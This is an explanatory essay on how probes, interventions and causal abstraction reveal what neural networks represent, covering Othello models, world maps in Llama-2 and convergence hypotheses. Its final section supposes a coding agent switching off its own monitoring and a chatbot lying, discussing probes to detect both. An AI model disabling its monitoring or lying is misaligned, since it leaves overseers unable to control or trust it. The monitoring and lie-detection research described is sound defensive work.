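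Better evidence for Egan comes from the questions that remain open after someone has chosen a meaning. At the second level, whether information is useful depends on how one describes the task. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant if a rat's task is to get through the maze, but it may matter if the task is to find food, because it affects whether the rat can climb out. Baker and colleagues say that the second level offers no way to settle which description is right. The third level doesn't remove the difficulty. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and triggers the snap, but they still argue about whether it represents food.

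## How can we tell what a neural network represents?

Neuroscientists can record from only part of a frog's brain at once, and they can't rerun the same snap with one neuron altered. Researchers who study artificial networks can record every internal state on any input, change any of those states, and run the input again. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what would be left to explain if we had this kind of access to brains, and they turn to artificial networks because we already have it there. If people disagree about what the frog's brain represents only because they lack data, they should be able to agree about what artificial networks represent.

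### How a probe and an intervention work

To find out whether a layer of a network carries information about some property, researchers train a probe, a small decoder whose only input is the layer's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a given input. Suppose the network plays a board game and the layer has just two neurons. The activations are (3, 1) and (5, 3) in two positions where a certain square belongs to the player about to move, and (1, 3) and (3, 5) in two positions where it belongs to the opponent. Neither neuron alone is enough to identify the owner, because each can be at 3 in both cases. But a probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 2 for the player's own square and −2 for the opponent's. A real probe learns how much weight to give each neuron from many labelled examples, and the researchers then test it on new ones.

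A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the network's state. In the example, adding (−2, +2) to the state (3, 1) gives (1, 3), a state that goes with an opponent's square. If the network uses the information, it should now choose its move as if the opponent held the square.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) describes problems with both probes and interventions. A probe more complex than the network might compute something from the activations that the network can't, so researchers prefer small probes that only take weighted sums, called linear probes. If a linear probe fails, a more complex one might still succeed. An intervention may have no effect because the network has a backup pathway. It may also change two properties at once, because the same activations can carry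 information about several. Researchers can check for this with a second probe, trained on the property they didn't mean to change.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often claim more than these methods support. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations produces more refusals, the change affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that it will work the same way on a new kind of prompt.

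### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known use of both methods began with *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022). Li and colleagues trained a small language model on millions of transcripts of Othello, a game where two players place black and white discs on a board and flip discs they trap. The transcripts were only lists of moves, such as "A4, E6, B3", and the network never saw a board or the rules. At its best, it continued games with legal moves 99.99% of the time.

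The network might have memorised which moves follow which. To test this, the researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, then tested it on games of every kind. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which is hard to explain if it was looking up stored sequences.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but more complex ones succeeded. When they changed the activations so that the probe read a different board, the network's predictions could change to match the new board.

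Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. The earlier researchers had labelled discs by colour, but the network had encoded them relative to that player. Some arithmetic shows why this could make such a difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. If the network stores m and t separately, a probe that takes weighted sums can recover m but not m × t, so it can't recover the disc's colour.

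Nanda and colleagues could also control the network by adding a vector, as in the example with two neurons. After they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", the network predicted moves legal on the altered board. Late in a game, however, the network often computed its move before it had computed the board. Almost every empty square is legal at that stage, so the network can predict legal moves without computing the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models.

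### Places, dates and detours

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, encodes the locations of places. They gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. For places not used to train the probes, the predictions formed a recognisable map of the world. Similar probes could estimate dates for historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

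Part of such a map may come from the probe. If the activations encoded only which country a town was in, a probe could learn from its labels where each country is and put every town near the middle of its own, producing something much like a world map. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training. Its predictions for those countries got worse but still tended to lie in the right direction. This suggests that the activations contain some information about how countries are arranged, though less than the first map seemed to show.

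A network can also contain a readable map without having a coherent picture of its world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those turns included streets that don't exist. Closing 1% of the streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, because it couldn't find its way after a detour. The researchers also tested whether Othello networks treat two sequences of moves alike when both lead to the same position. A network trained on randomly generated games did well, but one trained on championship games did not, although its moves were almost always legal. So the coherence of a network's picture can depend on its training data, and good performance on ordinary cases doesn't show that the picture is coherent.

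It is also unclear whether the map in Llama-2 is about cities or only about how people write about cities. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the answers people have given to such questions. Some think language models capture only relations among expressions. Some think the structure of a model's states can match the world closely enough to connect words with things. Others appeal to Kripke's view that a chain of speakers connects a name with its bearer, since people who belong to such chains wrote the training text. Still others think only chatbots refer to things, because people have given them feedback.

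Søgaard's objection to this last view is that a model might already be so good that the feedback changes nothing. The chatbot would then be an exact copy of the original model, yet on this view only the chatbot would refer to anything. Defenders of teleosemantics accept a similar result for Davidson and Swampman. Søgaard prefers a mixed view, on which the reference of words like "red" depends more on structure and the reference of names depends more on chains of speakers. On that view, a probe could show that a model places "Paris" near "Versailles", but the word's history makes this a fact about the city in France rather than an identical city elsewhere.

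### Four conditions for representing something

Yetman wants a stricter notion of representation than the usual one in machine learning, and proposes that a state of a system represents a feature if:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit this information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions.
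4. The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

Yetman proposes that these conditions are sufficient together, but leaves open whether each is necessary. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but a driver doesn't use that information, so the map doesn't represent the ink. Yetman thinks the Othello network's board states meet all four conditions. The linear probe is evidence for the first two, and the interventions are evidence for the others. The network's legal moves alone would not have been enough evidence. Similarly, a woman who reaches her children's school from an unfamiliar street may have a map in her head, or she may just have taken every right turn.

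Other philosophers add that a representation must be able to misrepresent, because mistakes explain failures. Yetman disagrees. A driver with a perfect map will keep getting lost if she holds it the wrong way round, and a driver who uses only the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right. So a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure.

That is true, but we still need to know what makes the second map wrong about the other streets. Yetman's conditions don't settle this, because one state can meet them for several features at once. A state that turns on for horses and for some cows at night could meet the conditions for both "horse" and "horse or cow at night". Yetman says the conditions concern whether language models have representations, not how to determine the content of those representations.

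### Content from a place in a causal model

Geiger and colleagues go further towards specifying content. Suppose the task is to look at two shapes and two faces, and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. A simple way to solve this is to compute three values in order. B₁ is 1 if the shapes match and 0 otherwise. B₂ is 1 if the faces match and 0 otherwise. C, the answer, is "yes" if B₁ equals B₂ and "no" otherwise.

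To see whether a network solves the task in this way, researchers look for states that behave like B₁ and B₂. They run the network on one example in which both pairs match, so the answer is "yes", and on another in which the faces differ. Then they repeat the first run but replace the state they think is B₂ with its value from the second run. If they are right, the network should now output "no", even though both pairs in the input match. They do this for many pairs of examples.

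In an earlier experiment, Geiger and other colleagues could not find groups of neurons that played these parts in a trained network. They found suitable states after rotating the space of activations, replacing the neurons' values with weighted sums of them. The vehicle is then a pattern across many neurons, like the difference between the two neurons' values in the board game.

On this account, the state that corresponds to B₂ has the content "these two faces have the same expression" because of its place in the causal model. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and the answer already have content, so they explain how intermediate states get their content from these. Llama-2's inputs and answers are words, so this account doesn't answer Søgaard's question about cities.

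Suppose the network treats one particular smile and one particular frown as the same, and so gives a wrong answer. The disjunction problem arises again if we try to justify saying, as seems natural, that its state misrepresents those faces. We could write a second causal model that differs from the first only in defining this smile and this frown as matching. The second model fits the network perfectly, and under it the network has made no error.

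Geiger and colleagues recognise this and reply that misrepresentation in such states seems to depend on preferring a causal model that fits the network slightly less well. One reason to prefer that model, which is close to teleosemantics, is that a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it. Another is that it is simpler and may predict better, much as Dennett's description of five black bars is useful despite a few flipped dots.

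We can also narrow down what a state represents by testing predictions about new cases. If a child has solved the task by computing B₁ and B₂, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should be able to solve it with arrows in place of faces. If she can't, her state didn't represent sameness in general. The same test works for networks, and it requires no assumption about what the state was selected for. But it can't distinguish two contents that lead us to expect the same behaviour in every new case.

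### How cheap is a match?

Newman proved that a match between two structures is trivial if any relation counts. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks under some assumptions. If researchers may use any mapping between a network's states and an algorithm's steps, then the network implements every algorithm that solves its task. As Geiger and colleagues summarise it, the proof assumes roughly that the network solves the task, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and has layers that lose almost no information.

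In the comparison of faces, for example, if a layer still contains everything about both faces, a sufficiently complex mapping can compare them itself and assign the value 1 to every state in which they match. The researchers would then find B₂ in a network that never compares faces at that stage. Probes carry the same risk when they can perform computations that the network does not.

One response is to allow only linear mappings. These have worked for many tasks, but small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store the sequences in a clearly non-linear way, so banning complex mappings might exclude real representations. Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, but deny that every one of them explains what it does. A mapping unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to predict what it will do with new inputs. In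 their view, a good explanation depends on what researchers want to know. This resembles Egan's view, but researchers' interests don't determine whether a mapping predicts new cases correctly.

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) found that matches also come easily in a more practical setting. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. A language model then labels each item, for example "legal contracts", based on the passages that activate it most strongly. The label scores well if it can be used to predict which new passages will activate the item. Heap and colleagues applied this method to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, whose weights were random. Many of the features seemed interpretable even though these networks had learned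 nothing.

This can happen because text has structure of its own. Even a random network gives the same word the same initial activations each time, so an item in the dictionary may turn on whenever "contract" appears. The label "contract" would correctly describe when the item is active, but the network has not learned to use the item, so the item fails Yetman's last two conditions. Joshi and colleagues likewise write that a good label distinguishes the passages that activate a feature from others but does not confirm that the feature has a causal role.

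A sensible precaution is to run the same method on a copy of the network with random weights and count only what the trained network adds. It also helps to intervene on the network's activity. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and held it at ten times its original value. The model then brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and identified itself as the bridge.

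### Do different networks converge on one picture of reality?

If unrelated networks ended up with the same internal structure, this might be a sign that they had found something real. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this is happening, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text, using photographs with captions. For each photograph, they found the ten others that the image network treated as most similar. They then found the ten captions that the language model treated as most similar to that photograph's caption, and counted how many of these belonged to the ten photographs. This overlap, along with other measures of similarity, tended to grow as models got larger and better. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of the reality behind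 both pictures and text.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can raise some of these scores. Many measures compare all the activations at once, and for a fixed number of photographs, wider layers score higher on them by chance, even if the networks are unrelated. The count of shared neighbours is much less affected. With 1,001 photographs and ten neighbours per photograph, two unrelated networks should share an average of 10/1000, or 1%, of their neighbours, regardless of width.

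Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks will match, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. This gives deeper networks more chances of a lucky match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions among the photographs and finding the best score again. After many shuffles, they know what score c chance alone will rarely exceed. The corrected score is:

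(best score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the best score doesn't exceed c. For example, if the best score is 0.40 and c is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. After this correction, the convergence that Huh and colleagues had seen on the global measures largely disappeared. The agreement about neighbours remained, but not agreement about how far away the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, on which networks converge only on local relations, on what is near what.

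*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the global measures depend on distances or similar quantities. To separate the two differences, the researchers linked all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that both trees shared. This measure is global but ignores distances. Agreement on it survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capability. When the researchers also required the lengths of the links to agree, the scores fell and the growth flattened, and the same happened with the neighbour measure. So networks seem to agree on which things belong together across the whole collection, but much less on how far apart they are.

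This is a real discovery about networks, and Newman's objection doesn't make it trivial, because the researchers specify which relations to compare. But Landau and Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that similarity between models can't show what the models represent. Suppose an image network and a language model both group cows at night with horses. Their agreement doesn't tell us whether both represent "horse or cow at night" and are correct, or both represent "horse" and misclassify the cows.

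Networks may also agree because people took the photographs and wrote the captions used to train them, and chose what was worth recording. The networks could be converging on what people notice rather than on reality itself. Landau and Keren accept a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To go further, they recommend studying what particular activations do when a model performs a task, and which later parts of the model use them.

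### Is the feature wrong, or the label?

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen apply the problem of error to this kind of research. Imagine a network that cleans up noisy pictures. Given a dim picture of a cow, it activates its horse feature and produces a picture of a horse. A researcher looking for a feature that is active only when there are horses will reject this one, or may call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. But the feature may have a single meaning and sometimes activate in error. Wentworth concludes that correlations can't determine what the feature means, and that we should also ask what training optimised it to do. He offers this as proof that a solution is possible, though it may not be the best one.

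A network's training history is easier to study than a frog's because researchers can keep the data and save copies of the network during training. But if the training pictures included no cows in dim light, that history may not settle what the feature represents, an objection Fodor raised to Dretske's appeal to learning. One reader of the dialogue suggests looking at future selection instead, so that the feature's responses to cows count as errors if further training would eliminate them. Researchers could try this with a network, though the result would depend on which pictures they used.

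Another reader questions whether single features have functions, because training optimises the whole network. A network could recognise everything perfectly with parts that each respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them in suitable combinations. A part's response to a submarine would then not be an error.

We can judge a state's errors by the predictions it leads to, as with the ghost by the door, without appealing to its history. If the horse feature leads an observer to expect brown fur and black and white patches with equal probability, it may mean "horse or cow at night". This method works well for the network that cleans up pictures, because we can compare the horse it produces with the original cow. It is harder to apply to a state in the middle of a language model, which may slightly affect thousands of later predictions.

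The mistake may also be the researcher's. If she considers only labels for real things, such as "horse", she will find errors that disappear once she allows "looks like a horse". Her method may also distort what it finds. A sparse autoencoder might produce a cat feature that responds to raccoons although the network's own cat detector doesn't. Or the detector might respond to raccoons and a later layer might correct it, which researchers can test by following the signal through the network. But they shouldn't always change the label to remove the errors, because a label like "whatever turns this feature on" is never wrong but tells us nothing about what the feature represents.

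*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that early work on image classifiers suggested individual neurons might encode attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge", but that many researchers now think networks spread their features across many neurons.

Whether a neuron has one job or several depends partly on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to horses and weakly to some cows might have one job that it does imperfectly, or it might have two. We could support the first description by checking whether later layers treat both responses alike and whether the weak responses make the network's predictions worse. If the weak responses instead improve its predictions about cows, the neuron seems to have a second job. These tests can make our label for the neuron much better, even if they give us no reason to prefer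 "horse" to "horse-shaped animal".

### When is a translation of activations correct?

Researchers could also try to translate a network's activations into whole sentences. Suppose a tool translates a chatbot's activations as "The user is a doctor". The activations may not have the same content as that sentence. If the tool is itself a language model, it may detect only that the conversation is about dosages and infer that the user is a doctor. To check for this, researchers could use conversations in which the obvious inference is wrong, such as one where a novelist asks about dosages for a scene. They could also change the activations until the translation reads "The user is a novelist", and see whether the chatbot starts to answer as it would answer a novelist.

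A translation that passes both tests is a good guide to what the chatbot will do, but it might still be too specific. "The user is a doctor" and "The user wants technical language" may predict the same answers until a doctor asks for a simple explanation to give a patient. The translation may also leave out how the chatbot uses the information, because the same state could be part of a guess, a pretence or a settled assumption that the user is a doctor. Williams and colleagues point out that believing the house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire, and that researchers have hardly studied whether networks contain such a distinction.

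A network may also have more than one correct translation. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder may find one feature for dogs or several for different breeds. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is always a single true way to divide up a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the real level, and a coarse translation and a fine one might likewise both be right.

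### Which questions need a theory of content?

Often researchers only need to predict or control behaviour. Suppose a company wants a warning before a coding agent switches off its own monitoring. It can record activations from past incidents, train a probe on them, and measure how many new incidents the probe catches and how many false alarms it gives. The company can do this without knowing what the activations are about. Likewise, researchers can test on many requests whether adding a vector makes a chatbot refuse dangerous ones without changing its other answers, even if they don't know what the vector represents.

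These methods become risky when conditions change. A probe may have learned the style of the old incidents and would then miss an agent that works differently. A hypothesis about content, such as that the state represents the monitor as an obstacle, helps researchers think of new situations to test the probe in. But they can treat it as a hypothesis about behaviour and drop it if its predictions fail. Here it is enough to follow Byrnes's advice and describe which parts match and which don't.

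Lie detection depends more on content. Williams and colleagues use the standard definition of lying, on which a liar states something she doesn't believe. A chatbot that is merely mistaken can write the same sentence as one that is lying, so to catch a lie by looking inside the chatbot, we need to find a state that amounts to its belief and compare the content of that state with what it wrote.

Early attempts trained probes on true and false statements. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on a version of Llama, using six sets of statements. The probes did well until the researchers added "not" to the statements, when accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sets. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later built better datasets and used interventions to check that the states they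 found affected the model's outputs.

Better datasets can't rule out every alternative interpretation, because a state that tracks truth and a state that tracks what most people consider true will agree on nearly all ordinary statements. They differ where people are commonly wrong and the model can work out the right answer, which is also where a lie detector would be most useful. Researchers can look for such cases and check which state the model uses in its calculations and which it uses only to report popular opinion. This requires a rough theory of content, in which what a state represents depends on how the model uses it as well as what it correlates with. Researchers don't need to settle whether the first state represents truth or what a careful expert would conclude, unless they want to know whether the model is lying about a question that experts get wrong.
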